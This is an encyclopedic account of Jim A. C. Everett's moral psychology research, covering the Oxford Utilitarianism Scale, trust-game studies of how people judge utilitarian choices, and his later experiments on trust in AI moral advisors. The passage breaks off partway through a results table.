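# Jim A. C. Everett: a moral psychologist's path from Oxford to Kent and to the study of trust in AI

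## Training at Oxford and the study of utilitarian judgment, 2012–2019

Jim A. C. Everett is a social psychologist and Reader (associate professor) at the University of Kent, in England. He studies how people judge one another's moral decisions, how those judgments affect trust and, increasingly, how people react when a machine makes the decision. Much of his work concerns utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best total consequences, counting everyone equally. Everett helped create the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, a nine-item questionnaire that researchers have translated into more than a dozen languages.

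Studying why ordinary people accept or reject utilitarian conclusions led Everett to ask whether they trust people who reach them, and later to ask the same about artificial intelligence.

### Education and early research

Everett took a BA, an MSc and a D.Phil (Oxford's doctorate) at the University of Oxford, according to his University of Kent staff profile, *Dr Jim Everett*. In-Mind's *Jim A. C. Everett*, an author profile from his doctoral years, reports that his BA was a First in Psychology, Philosophy and Physiology. It adds that Miles Hewstone, a social psychologist who studies relations between groups, supervised his undergraduate thesis on intergroup conflict and then his MSc. At the time of that profile, Everett was working on altruism and intergroup conflict together.

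During his doctorate, Everett went to Harvard on a Fulbright Fellowship, as he recalls in the University of Kent's *Moral Minds* interview. He gave Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics as an affiliation, alongside the Department of Experimental Psychology, on a paper of December 2017, and the centre's page *Dr Jim A. C. Everett* lists him as a research associate. Before his appointment at Kent, he held a Marie Skłodowska-Curie postdoctoral fellowship at Leiden University in the Netherlands. None of these biographies dates the degrees or fellowships.

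The University of Kent's *Consulting & Advisory Work* page lists Everett's fellowships as Yale and Harvard, but not Leiden. The staff profile, the interview and the Uehiro Centre all list Harvard and Leiden, with the funder of each, and none mentions a Yale fellowship, so Harvard and Leiden are probably correct. Everett has worked closely with researchers at Yale, so a visit there is possible, but nothing else supports it.

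*Items where Author, Editor or other role is "Everett, Jim"*, the University of Kent's catalogue of his publications, lists early papers on a wide range of topics. Everett led a 2015 study, with Hewstone among the co-authors, of how different Islamic head coverings affect bias toward Muslim women. He also led a 2015 paper on default options in charitable giving and co-authored a 2014 paper, led by Lucius Caviola, on whether donors attend to administration costs or to lives saved. He was the sole author of a 12-item scale of social and economic conservatism, published in 2013. With Brian Earp, a frequent collaborator, he worked on psychology's replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings do not recur when others repeat the experiment. Earp led their 2014 attempt to replicate the "Macbeth effect", a supposed link between guilt and the urge to wash. Everett led a 2015 essay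 on why replication is a social dilemma for early-career researchers. During his doctorate he also began running experiments with Molly Crockett on moral judgment and trust.

### Sacrificial dilemmas and the 2015 studies

Psychologists have mostly studied utilitarian judgment through sacrificial dilemmas, imagined cases in which harming one person would save several others. In the best-known pair, a runaway trolley is heading for five people. In the switch case, someone can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. According to *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, researchers have treated approval of the sacrifice as utilitarian, because it kills one person to save five, and refusal as deontological, because it respects a norm against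 killing. In a deontological judgment, duties or rights can forbid an act even when it would do more good.

Joshua Greene and colleagues used such answers to develop an influential theory that deontological judgments come from fast emotional reactions and utilitarian ones from effortful reasoning. Some philosophers took this as support for utilitarianism. Several teams then found that people with more psychopathic traits were more willing to approve the sacrifice. That finding is hard to reconcile with a favourable view of these judgments, because utilitarians are supposed to care about everyone, whereas psychopaths are known for being selfish.

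Guy Kahane, a philosopher at the Uehiro Centre, thought the problem was the label "utilitarian". In *Sidetracked by trolleys* (2015), he argued that the core of utilitarianism is the impartial pursuit of everyone's good, and that rejecting a rule against harm merely follows from it. An egoist rejects the same rule for different reasons. If approving the sacrifice expressed impartial concern, people who approve it should also show more concern for others elsewhere, such as poor people in distant countries.

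Kahane, Everett, Earp, Miguel Farias and the philosopher Julian Savulescu tested this prediction in *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (2015), with Kahane as lead author and Everett as second. They ran four online studies in the United States, with 194, 283, 190 and 232 people after exclusions. Participants answered footbridge-type dilemmas, in which the harm is physical and close at hand, and then completed other measures.

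Study 1 added a psychopathy questionnaire and six cases of business misconduct, such as an executive who pads an expense account. Participants who scored higher on psychopathy approved more of the sacrifice (a correlation of .29, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), as did those who were more lenient toward the misconduct (.25). In Study 2, participants imagined a $100 bonus that they could keep or give to a charity working in poor countries. Those who approved of more sacrifices gave slightly less (−.12) and agreed somewhat more with the claim that only self-interested action is rational (.16). The link with giving disappeared once the researchers controlled for psychopathy.

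The later studies moved closer to what utilitarians actually recommend. Participants in Study 3 answered questions about real obligations, such as whether well-off Westerners must help the poor abroad or make sacrifices for future generations. Their answers were unrelated to their judgments about the sacrificial dilemmas (−.03). For Study 4, the team wrote seven "greater good" dilemmas, which spell out that the impartial choice does more good. In one, the choice is between saving one's own mother and saving an important peace negotiator. Responses to these dilemmas were also unrelated to judgments about the sacrificial ones (−.04).

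The consistency of this result across four sets of questions is stronger evidence than any single correlation, but it is still a pattern of null findings. A sample of 232 has about an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .18, so the studies could easily have missed a weaker link. In the one test with real money, Study 4, participants could donate from a bonus of up to $1, and 41% gave nothing. Donations correlated with responses to neither the sacrificial dilemmas nor the greater good ones, so they don't show which set better predicts generosity. The studies do establish that approving of the footbridge push is a poor proxy for a utilitarian outlook, but they provide less evidence about why people approve of it.

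### Building the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

If the dilemmas capture only part of utilitarianism, researchers need a way to measure the rest, and Kahane, Everett and colleagues (2017) offered one in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*. The paper appeared online in December 2017 and in *Psychological Review* in 2018. Kahane is listed first, but the University of Kent describes Everett as joint first author. Earp and Savulescu were again co-authors, joined by Caviola, Crockett and Nadira Faber. The paper won the 2019 Wegner Theoretical Innovation Award from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology.

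The two-dimensional model divides utilitarianism into two parts, each of which departs from common-sense morality. The first, instrumental harm, is the view that harming some people is permissible when it brings about a greater good. The second, impartial beneficence, is the view that everyone's welfare must be given equal weight, strangers and family alike. A consistent utilitarian accepts both, but according to the model, the two are largely unrelated in people who are not philosophers.

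To build the scale, the team collected more than 200 items from earlier studies. Most were variations on pushing someone or pulling a switch, so the team also drew on the philosophical literature and ended up with 94 statements. Eleven moral philosophers, including Peter Singer and several opponents of utilitarianism, rated how well each statement distinguished utilitarians from everyone else. The team then cut some statements and reworded others, leaving 77, and asked 960 Americans how much they agreed with each.

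The team then used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of items that people tend to answer alike. After ten rounds, in which the team dropped weak items, four groups remained. Two became the subscales. The team dropped the third, about lying and promise-breaking, because its items fitted together badly and because few people of any persuasion think a lie is never permissible. It dropped the fourth, a rejection of traditional rules about matters such as sex and punishment, because plenty of non-utilitarians reject those rules too. On the comparative fit index, where 1 is perfect and the team had set a threshold of .95, the two-factor model scored .967, compared with .913 when the traditional-morality items were included. The two-factor model scored .975 in a new sample of 282 people.

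That second sample matters because the team had pruned the items using the same 960 people on whom it first tested the fit. Kahane and colleagues also cite the two-factor version's lower scores on two information criteria, the AIC and BIC. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because those criteria are only valid for comparing models of the same items, and cutting six items lowers the scores almost automatically.

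The final scale has five statements on impartial beneficence and four on instrumental harm. One of the five is that people "should care about the well-being of all human beings on the planet equally", without favouring those close to them. One of the four is that "Sometimes it is morally necessary for innocent people to die as collateral damage", provided that more people survive overall. Respondents answer from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), and each score is a simple average. Here are two invented respondents:

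| Statement, abridged | Respondent A | Respondent B |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice a leg if only that will save a life | 6 | 1 |
| Give a kidney to someone with kidney failure | 5 | 1 |
| Care about everyone on the planet equally | 7 | 2 |
| Failing to help is as wrong as doing harm | 6 | 3 |
| It is wrong to keep unneeded money that could do good | 6 | 4 |
| **Impartial beneficence** | **6.0** | **2.2** |
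| Harm one innocent person to help several | 2 | 6 |
| Use brief political oppression for general happiness | 1 | 6 |
| Torture an innocent person to stop a bomb | 1 | 6 |
| Accept innocent deaths as collateral damage | 2 | 7 |
| **Instrumental harm** | **1.5** | **6.25** |
| **Overall score** | **4.0** | **4.0** |

Respondent A, who would give away a kidney but never push anyone off a bridge, has the same overall score as Respondent B, who is close to the reverse. The team therefore advises researchers to rely on the subscales. A battery of sacrificial dilemmas would very probably class B as the utilitarian, although A is arguably much closer to what Singer has in mind. Few people score high on both subscales; only 4% of the 282 respondents averaged 5 or more overall.

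The subscales correlated only weakly in that sample (.14) and hardly at all among the 960 (.04). Empathic concern (sympathy for people in trouble) rose with impartial beneficence (.33) and fell with instrumental harm (−.16). Psychopathy rose with instrumental harm (.30) but had no reliable relation to impartial beneficence (.09). This largely explains the earlier puzzle, because the studies that linked psychopathy to utilitarian judgment had measured only willingness to harm. Neither subscale was related to enjoyment of effortful thinking. One might expect otherwise from Greene's theory, although enjoying such thinking is not the same as doing it.

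Agreement with an explicit statement of utilitarian theory also correlated more strongly with impartial beneficence (.37) than with instrumental harm (.16). Unexpectedly, people higher in impartial beneficence found the sacrifices in footbridge-style dilemmas slightly less wrong (a correlation of −.21 with wrongness ratings). The 2015 studies had found nothing comparable. Kahane and colleagues suggest that a change in wording may be responsible, since the new dilemmas asked what a third person should do. The link may also be real but small.

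The team justified putting two nearly unrelated dimensions in one questionnaire with data from 81 people working in moral philosophy, more than half of them graduate students. Their scores on the two subscales correlated at .75, and their overall scores correlated at .76 with how utilitarian they considered themselves. The two dimensions do go together, then, among people who have thought about the theory. The .75 is probably too high, though, because the team deliberately recruited from both utilitarian-leaning institutions, such as the Centre for Effective Altruism, and conservative ones, such as the Anscombe Bioethics Centre, and sampling from both ends of a spectrum inflates a correlation. The correlation was about as high among graduate students as among their seniors, so long experience does not seem to be what connects the two dimensions.

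### The CNI model and later tests of the scale

Bertram Gawronski and colleagues also thought that sacrificial dilemmas mixed up different things, but they kept the dilemmas and changed the design. In the footbridge case, someone who refuses to push may be respecting the norm against killing or may just prefer not to act, and someone who pushes may care about the five or may not mind killing. The CNI model, described in *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), separates these motives by presenting each dilemma in four variants, which differ in whether the benefits of acting outweigh the costs and whether a norm forbids or demands the act. Answers that change with the benefits show sensitivity to consequences (C), and answers that change with the norm show sensitivity to norms (N). The model also measures a preference for inaction (I) across all four variants. The original battery had 24 dilemmas, and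 Körner and colleagues later doubled it to make it more suitable for comparing individuals, according to the review *To kill or not to kill* (2023).

A man who would push the stranger to spare five workers a bruise as readily as to save their lives would pass for a utilitarian in an ordinary sacrificial dilemma, where lives are always at stake. The CNI variants would show that he is not one. The Oxford scale might not, because all four of its instrumental harm statements describe harm that serves some larger purpose. Kahane and colleagues thought it unlikely that many people would approve of harm whatever the outcome. Yet when they found that instrumental harm was associated with less concern for the environment (−.21), they concluded that the subscale probably also picks up a general indifference to harm and destruction. Both views are difficult to hold with confidence, and the CNI design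 is better at separating utilitarian judgment from such indifference.

The CNI model does not replace the other half of the scale. A person can be highly sensitive to consequences in a CNI dilemma without valuing strangers as much as family or being willing to give up anything. The Oxford team had made this objection to process dissociation, the earlier method that Gawronski's group extended, and it applies to the CNI model for the same reason. In *Switching tracks?* (2020), Everett, now the lead author, and Kahane restated the broader point that sacrificial dilemmas capture one conflict between utilitarianism and common sense, and that studying radical impartiality takes other methods. Despite this disagreement, Everett and Gawronski were both co-authors of a 2021 paper on alcohol and moral judgment.

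Other researchers have tested the two-dimensional model more directly by giving the scale to new populations. Ambrasė, Hendrickx and colleagues (2025), in *The German translation of the Oxford utilitarianism scale*, surveyed 378 people in 2019, most of them young and well educated. The subscales correlated at .04, as in the large American sample. A single-factor model fit the nine items poorly, with a fit index of .382. The two-factor model reached .923, below the original threshold of .95, and rose to .962 after the team allowed two pairs of similar items to overlap (the items about the leg and the kidney, and those about equal concern and giving money away). Again, people who gave more impartial answers to greater good dilemmas were slightly more accepting of sacrifice (.11). This supports the suspicion that the 2015 studies missed a small positive link.

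Impartial beneficence looks like the less settled of the two dimensions. Ambrasė and colleagues report that other researchers have proposed splitting it into general beneficence, self-sacrifice and the idea that failing to help is as bad as harming. They reject a full revision because, they argue, utilitarianism is committed to all three. That is a good philosophical reason, but it does not show that the attitudes go together in ordinary people, and the Oxford team had itself argued that ideas can belong together in a philosophical theory without going together in people's minds. There were already signs of a division in the team's 2015 data. In Study 4 the greater good dilemmas fell into two groups, one about making personal sacrifices and one about favouring family or country. People higher in psychopathy were less willing to make the personal sacrifices but more willing to put the greater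 good before their family. Three of the scale's five beneficence statements are about self-sacrifice, and only one mentions people close to us.

Results from other languages are mixed. French, Spanish and Turkish validations found two factors, but some translations in a study covering many languages produced a different structure, and in the Turkish validation the links with empathy were the reverse of the original ones. The figures that fit the model least well come from a Chinese version in *People Who Identify with All of Humanity* (2026). Reliability coefficients rise as the items in a set correlate with one another, and that study reports .79 for impartial beneficence, .86 for instrumental harm and .89 for all nine items together. The combined figure could hardly be so high if the subscales were unrelated. The three coefficients imply a correlation between the subscales of roughly .7,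 about what the Oxford team found among philosophers. The same calculation reproduces the published correlation of .04 from the German coefficients, so the method seems sound.

The cause might be a real cultural difference, an effect of the translation, or a habit of agreeing with questionnaire statements. The scale cannot distinguish that habit from utilitarian views because agreement counts as the utilitarian answer on every item. Adding statements that a utilitarian would reject would help to tell these explanations apart.

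## How moral choices affect trust: the work with Molly Crockett, 2016–2023

While helping to develop measures of utilitarian attitudes, Everett also studied how people react to those attitudes in others. Everett's main collaborator was Molly Crockett, a psychologist who was in the same department at Oxford when the research began and later moved to Yale. They wanted to know whether people place more trust in someone who would sacrifice one person to save five or in someone who refuses. Everett later extended these experiments to AI advisors.

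### Partner choice and the trust game

People's immediate moral reactions tend to follow rules, such as the rule against killing, even when breaking the rule would save more lives. Everett, Crockett and David Pizarro, a psychologist at Cornell University, started by asking why these reactions are so common if they can lead to worse outcomes.

Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016), in *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, looked for the answer in partner choice, an idea from evolutionary biology. People choose whom to cooperate with and gradually drop partners who contribute little, so a trait that makes someone an attractive partner can spread. Rejecting harm might be such a trait because it makes a person seem predictable. Someone who believes stealing is always wrong looks like a safer partner than someone who believes it depends on the consequences, who might one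 day decide that stealing from you is justified. Refusing to harm also suggests empathy. The 2015 studies with Kahane gave that inference some support by linking approval of sacrifices to psychopathy.

If this is right, people should be willing to risk money on those who reject harm, as well as speak well of them. The team tested this with a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the receiver decides how much to return. Suppose the sender has 10 credits and sends 6, which the experimenter triples to 18. If the receiver returns half, the sender finishes with 13 and the receiver with 9. If the receiver returns nothing, the sender finishes with 4. The sender gains only if more than a third of the tripled money comes back, and so has to judge the receiver's character.

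### The 2016 experiments

In the first study, 195 Americans read two people's answers to the footbridge case. One approved of pushing the man because "it is better to save five lives rather than one", and the other said that killing is just wrong. Participants rated the one who rejected the push as more moral and more trustworthy, by more than a standard deviation on each scale. Another 144 people then played the trust game for real money, each with a single partner. They sent 59% of their money to a partner who rejected the push and 40% to one who approved of it, a difference of about half a standard deviation (d = 0.46). When asked which partner they would prefer, 74% chose the one who rejected the push.

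The preference did not hold in every dilemma. In the trapdoor case, someone drops the man onto the track by flipping a switch, without touching him. In the soldier case, a man caught in an enemy trap begs his leader not to leave him to be tortured to death, and the leader could stab him to spare him the torture.

| Dilemma | Participants | Approved of the killing themselves | Sent to a partner who approved | Sent to a partner who rejected it |
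|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbridge | 144 | 28% | 40% | 59% |
| Trapdoor | 101 | 39% | 56% | 67% |
| Switch | 122 | 73% | 59% | 53% |
| Soldier | 145 | 75% | 64% | 51% |

The small difference in the switch case was not statistically significant. A larger experiment with 740 people confirmed the contrast between the two cases. Partners who rejected the sacrifice received more in the footbridge case, but transfers did not reliably differ in the switch case. Everett and colleagues concluded that people distrust those who would use a person as a mere means. In the footbridge case, the man's body stops the trolley, whereas in the switch case the one worker's death is a side effect.

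They explained the soldier case with contractualism, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is right if people would fairly agree to it. On this reading, the partner who would kill the soldier is a contractualist who respects the soldier's wishes, and the partner who would not is a strict rule-follower. Participants trusted the contractualist with more money (d = 0.33) but, oddly, rated the rule-follower as more moral (d = 0.47).

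The label "contractualist" is questionable, because this partner's stated reason was that killing is acceptable if it reduces suffering, which a utilitarian could also say. The team recognized this and ran a follow-up with 454 people, in which the soldier explicitly asked either to be killed or to be spared, and partners gave different reasons for their answers. Participants sent more money to partners whose answer matched the soldier's wishes. Among those partners, the reason made no detectable difference, so utilitarians did as well as contractualists. This supports the idea that people value respect for others' wishes, but not the idea that they reward contractualist reasoning.

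In an experiment with 292 people, some partners said their decision had been very difficult and others said it had been very easy. Participants judged a utilitarian partner's morality less harshly if the partner reported difficulty (d = 0.55), but they did not send noticeably more money. The team could not tell whether reported difficulty affects moral ratings but not behaviour, or whether transfers are just a noisier measure.

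FORRT's *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records one attempt to replicate the basic finding, by Dries Bostyn and Arne Roets in 2017, and lists it as successful.

### Friends, spouses and political leaders

All of these dilemmas were about killing, so they tested reactions to instrumental harm. In *The costs of being consequentialist*, Everett, Faber and colleagues (2018) tested reactions to impartial beneficence, the other dimension of the Oxford scale, in four studies with 2,086 people. "Consequentialist" here means roughly what this account has called utilitarian. The team preregistered the last three studies, recording its hypotheses and analyses in advance. In one new dilemma, a woman could spend a weekend with her lonely mother or help rebuild strangers' houses after a flood. In another, a woman could pay for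 her grandson's car repairs or give the money to a health charity working in poor countries.

In all four studies, participants thought that someone who favoured the strangers would make a worse friend and spouse. On a seven-point scale in Study 1, the woman who helped her family scored 6.1 as a friend, and the woman who helped strangers scored 5.1. But the woman who helped strangers scored higher as a political leader, by 5.1 to 4.5. This makes some sense, because people may not want a president who favours friends, even though they want their own friends to favour them.

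The leadership advantage is the less certain of the two findings. It appeared again in Study 2 (4.5 against 4.1), but there was no difference in Study 3, and the gap of about a quarter of a point in Study 4 could easily be due to chance. Studies 3 and 4 used only the dilemma about money and had about half as many people judging impartiality as Study 2, so they could have missed a small effect.

Study 2 also included a trust game with 953 participants. After the dilemmas about impartiality, they sent almost exactly the same amount to both kinds of partner, between 18 and 19 of their 30 cents. After the sacrificial dilemmas, they sent 20 cents to a partner who rejected the harm and 17 to one who approved of it. The difference was smaller than in 2016 (d = 0.23), and it came entirely from a new dilemma about testing a vaccine on unwilling people. The footbridge case alone no longer produced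 a reliable difference. Everett and colleagues suspected that online participants had seen it too often.

The amounts also show that transfers do not measure trust alone. The experimenters doubled the money sent in this game, so a sender needed half of the doubled amount back to break even. Participants expected to get back 38% from the partner who rejected the sacrifice and 31% from the one who approved of it, but they still sent more than half of what they had. They were probably being generous to some extent. Since the team assigned partners at random, generosity does not explain the difference between the two partners.

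The wording of the partners' answers may have mattered too. In Study 3, the partner who refused to sacrifice anyone acknowledged that doing so would save more lives, while the partner who approved acknowledged no argument against it. Study 4 removed the acknowledgement, and the gap in moral ratings fell from about 1.5 standard deviations to 0.7. The studies used separate samples, so the comparison is loose, but much of the earlier gap may have arisen because participants gave the refusing partner credit for appearing to have considered both sides.

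Study 3 is a rare test of whether people who reject harm are better partners. Its 485 participants played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do better if both cooperate but each gains by betraying the other. Those who had made utilitarian judgments cooperated 77% of the time, compared with 64% for the rest. The difference was not reliable in the full analysis, but it gives no sign that people who reject harm cooperate more. This is a difficulty for the partner-choice account, since people should eventually stop choosing partners based on a signal that carries no information. The team replied that a single game with an anonymous stranger is the wrong test, because deontological duties matter most in lasting relationships. That is reasonable, but it leaves a central assumption of the account untested.

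### Leaders in the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments had to make decisions with the same structure as these dilemmas. Everett and Colombatto shared first authorship of *Moral dilemmas and trust in leaders during a global health crisis* (2021), Crockett was corresponding author, and more than 30 other researchers contributed. The study was a Registered Report, meaning that the journal reviewed and accepted its design before the researchers collected the data. They collected data in 22 countries on six continents from late November to late December 2020, and 23,929 people remained after the main exclusions.

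Participants read about leaders who took one side or the other in a current debate. Three of the debates concerned instrumental harm:

- whether to consider reopening schools and the economy or stay in lockdown
- whether to give younger and healthier patients priority for ventilators
- whether to make contact-tracing devices compulsory

The other two concerned impartial beneficence. One was whether a country should keep its own medicines or send them wherever they would do the most good, and the other was the same choice about protective equipment.

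The team measured trust in two ways. In the self-report task, for which 17,591 people gave valid responses, participants rated how trustworthy the leader was and said whether they would trust the leader's advice on other issues. In the behavioural task, which had 12,638 valid responses, participants voted on which of two people would control $87.89 that a separate group of 100 people had given to UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund. The winner could keep some of the money.

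On the seven-point trust scale, leaders who endorsed instrumental harm scored 3.35, against 4.95 for those who rejected it. Leaders who endorsed impartial beneficence were trusted more than those who rejected it, scoring 4.51 against 3.98. In the vote, 28% of participants chose the utilitarian leader in the debates about harm and 60% did in the debates about impartiality. The overall pattern appeared in all 22 countries, although it was weaker in China and Israel than in Norway or the United Arab Emirates.

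The evidence that endorsing harm reduces trust is stronger than the evidence that impartiality increases it. In the main planned analysis, which adjusted for demographics and participants' own policy preferences, the utilitarian leader received an estimated 21% of the vote in the harm dilemmas and 50% in the impartiality dilemmas, so impartial leaders did no better than their opponents. A second planned analysis, using a linear model, missed the team's significance threshold. The team attributed this to an overly complex model, and simpler versions did give the predicted result. But the original model accounted for there being only five dilemmas, and recruiting more participants cannot make up for that small number when generalising to other dilemmas.

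The vote may also have favoured impartial leaders. Someone who would send medicine abroad seems especially unlikely to steal from an international children's charity, whatever people think of their general character. The self-report results are reassuring on this point because those questions did not mention a charity.

Clara Colombatto led a paper with Everett, Crockett and colleagues on how sharing vaccines with other countries affects trust in leaders. *Vaccine Nationalism Counterintuitively Erodes Public Trust in Leaders* (2023) reported seven experiments with 4,215 people. Nationally representative samples in Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, all countries with large vaccine surpluses, had more trust in leaders who would redistribute doses than in those who would stockpile them. This was true even of the more nationalistic participants, and it also held for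 other diseases.

Professional civil servants predicted the opposite, that the public would trust the nationalistic leader more. A sample of non-experts also failed to predict the result. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people overestimate how self-interested others are. If so, governments may hoard vaccines partly because they wrongly fear a public backlash.

### Do people just trust those who agree with them?

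Most people reject the footbridge push, so most participants who distrusted a utilitarian partner were also distrusting someone who disagreed with them. Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets argued in *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) that researchers had underestimated the importance of agreement. An earlier replication by Bostyn and Roets had supported the original finding.

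Their study, also a Registered Report, recruited 1,400 people and kept 930. Most of those excluded had failed a comprehension question that the researchers later thought was confusing, but the main results were the same when they included everyone. Each participant played one trust game with an unknown partner and eight with partners whose answers to a dilemma they could see. In the dilemma, gas is leaking into a hospital room with several patients, and a doctor can have it vented into a room with one soldier. The researchers wrote 32 versions, varying five features such as whether the gas was lethal and how many patients were at risk.

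These features had little or no effect compared with participants' own opinions. On a five-point scale, people who favoured venting the gas trusted a utilitarian partner about 1.2 points more than a deontological one, while people who opposed it trusted the deontological partner about 0.8 points more. Because most participants favoured venting the gas, utilitarians earned more trust overall.

The table of results from 2016 fits this account well. Partners who rejected the killing received more money in the two dilemmas where most participants also rejected it, but not in the two where most approved. Bostyn and colleagues make the same point about the soldier. They also found that trust did not depend on whether the harm was a means or a side effect, which counts against the explanation Everett's team gave for the switch case. However, participants may have missed this contrast because it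 was subtle and depended on whether the soldier unknowingly turned on the ventilation.

In 2016, Everett's team had considered whether people simply prefer partners who share their moral judgment, and rejected this as a full explanation. In the footbridge studies, participants who approved of the push did not prefer partners who agreed with them. Some of these groups were too small to show much. Only about 40 of the 144 people in the real-money game approved, and the team split them between two kinds of partner. The experiment with 740 people is better evidence, because roughly 110 of them approved of the push. They still rated the partner who rejected it more highly on morality, but sent both partners about the same amount.

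The adjustment in the 2018 paper is less helpful. It accounted for how wrong each participant thought the utilitarian choice was, which corrects for some people giving higher ratings in general, but not for a tendency to give higher ratings to those who agree with them. Bostyn and colleagues report that this tendency appears in all three of the 2018 studies that used sacrificial dilemmas.

Everett and his colleagues suggested in 2016 that these results could be reconciled if people prefer those who agree with them and also, separately, prefer deontologists. The two preferences would add up for participants who reject the sacrifice and work against each other for those who approve of it. If the two are about equally strong in the footbridge case, participants who approve should show no preference, which is roughly what happened. In the hospital dilemma, the same reasoning gives a preference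 for agreement of about 1.0 point (the average of 1.2 and 0.8) and a separate preference for utilitarians of about 0.2 points. Agreement therefore had a much stronger influence there, and the general preference for deontologists had disappeared.

That calculation covers only one dilemma, and Bostyn and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to others, especially those in which most people reject the sacrifice. Their pilot study partly addresses this concern, since its 272 participants judged both the footbridge dilemma and a case about flooding a small town to save a larger one, and in both they favoured partners who shared their view. The main study's procedure may have exaggerated the effect, though, because participants had to state their own opinion after every game, which repeatedly drew their attention to whether they and their partner agreed.

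Agreement probably explains less of the findings on leaders. In the 2021 vote, adjusting for demographics and policy preferences reduced the gap between the two kinds of debate from 32 percentage points to 19 in the linear models, but hardly changed it in the other models. In the vaccine study, even nationalistic participants trusted leaders who shared doses, although a nationalist might favour sharing because it helps to contain a disease.

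The challenge is more serious for the evolutionary explanation, because if people mainly trust those who agree with them, partner choice rewards whatever view is already common. That could help explain why deontological intuitions persist, but not how they became common.

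## The post at Kent and the first studies of machines as moral advisors, 2019–2025

Everett ran the pandemic study from the University of Kent, which he had joined as a Lecturer (assistant professor). He was a Senior Lecturer when the University of Kent (2021) reported one of that year's prizes, and a Reader by November 2022, when the university announced his European grant.

Keil's *Awards Announcement* (2020) named Everett as one of three winners of the European Association of Social Psychology's early-career award. In 2021 he won the Association for Psychological Science's Rising Star award, Kent's Starting Researcher Prize and the Early Career Trajectory Award of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. By then he had won early-career awards from the three largest international associations in the field, according to the University of Kent's *Jim Everett wins the SPSP Early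 Career Trajectory Award* (2021). The Trajectory Award goes to researchers four to six years past their PhD, which puts Everett's doctorate between about 2015 and 2017. He has since joined the Society's board of directors, and in 2025 he organised the European association's summer school at Kent.

### The move to AI

Everett's early staff profile at the University of Kent mentions impartiality, moral character, free will, group processes and the moral worth of animals, but not AI. By March 2021, his head of school, Robbie Sutton, was including trust in AI systems among Everett's contributions, in the university's *Dr Jim Everett is the recipient of an APS Rising Star Award* (2021).

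In 2021 the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a British public funder, gave Everett a New Investigator Grant of £300,000. In an interview with the University of Kent, he said that his later, larger European grant on trust in AI followed from it. In October 2021 he won a Philip Leverhulme Prize, one of thirty awarded each year, which gave him £100,000 for further research. The Leverhulme Trust cited his work in social psychology, moral psychology and experimental philosophy, not AI. But the prize and the ESRC grant both supported his main experiments on AI advisors, which Myers and Everett (2025) published as *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian and distrust utilitarian moral advisors*.

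Everett had smaller roles in two other papers on the subject. Edmond Awad, who had also worked on the pandemic study, led "Computational ethics" (2022), with Crockett and Everett among many co-authors. It proposes a framework for describing human moral judgment in computational terms and using the findings to build ethical AI systems. Konrad Bocian led a 2024 paper, with Lazaros Gonidis and Everett, on pressure from human and nonhuman agents to conform when judging someone's moral character. Everett also organised a conference on the moral psychology of AI in June 2023.

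### The same advice from a person or a machine

An artificial moral advisor is an AI system designed to help people make ethical decisions. Savulescu, one of Everett's regular co-authors, had explored the idea with Alberto Giubilini in 2018. In theory, such a system could be more consistent and less biased than a human expert, and available to anyone at any time.

Myers and Everett studied whether people would trust artificial advisors, not whether they should. Earlier research gave reason to doubt that they would. It had found algorithm aversion, the tendency to trust an algorithm less than a person even when it performs as well or better. For example, people who see a statistical model and a human make the same mistake lose confidence in the model faster. Moral advice also has no agreed measure of performance, because people often disagree about which answer is right.

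Simon Myers, the first author, is a behavioural scientist at Warwick Business School and is also affiliated with Kent. Everett supervised the project and obtained the funding. They preregistered all four studies, which had 2,604 participants living in the United Kingdom.

In one of the dilemmas, people are hiding in a cellar while enemy soldiers search for them, and someone has to decide whether to smother a crying baby so that the soldiers don't find everyone. Participants first gave their own opinion on a scale from 1 to 7, then read a recommendation from an advisor. A utilitarian advisor said that killing the one person would have better consequences overall. A non-utilitarian advisor said that killing is just wrong, even when it has good consequences. Half of the participants learned that their advisors were human, and the other half learned that their advisors were AI systems.

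Participants then rated how trustworthy the advisor was, how willing they were to trust it on other issues, and how much they would blame someone who followed the advice. Finally, they said whether they expected to agree with the advisor about a different moral problem.

The human and AI advisors gave identically worded recommendations, but their descriptions differed. The human drew on "knowledge about the ethics and similar cases", and the AI drew on "advancements in machine learning about moral cases". Some participants may have preferred advice based on knowledge of ethics to advice based on machine learning, regardless of whether the advisor was human. The experiments cannot separate that preference from a preference for human advisors.

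Study 1 had 1,008 participants, each of whom saw two dilemmas. In one, the death was a means of saving the others, as with the baby. In the other, it was a side effect, as in a dilemma much like the hospital gas leak that Bostyn and colleagues used. Study 2, with 1,030 participants, kept the dilemmas about using a death as a means and replaced the side-effect dilemmas with ones about impartial beneficence. One of these closely resembled the 2018 dilemma about a lonely mother and strangers' houses. In another, a man could donate to an effective charity in distant countries or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school.

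### Two kinds of distrust

In both studies, participants trusted AI advisors less than human ones. They were also less willing to rely on AI advisors in future and more inclined to blame anyone who followed their advice. The published test statistics imply a moderate gap in trust, roughly 0.4 standard deviations if one averages each participant's two ratings. Participants still tended to rate the AI advisors above the midpoint of the trust scale.

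The effect of utilitarian advice depended on the dilemma:

| Dilemmas | Participants who favoured the utilitarian option | Trust in utilitarian advisors, compared with non-utilitarian ones | The same comparison, controlling for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death as a side effect (Study 1) | 70% | Higher | Lower |
| Death as a means (Study 1) | 42% | Lower | Lower |
| Death as a means (Study 2) | 45% | Lower | Lower |
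| Impartial beneficence (Study 2) | 22% | Lower | No reliable difference |

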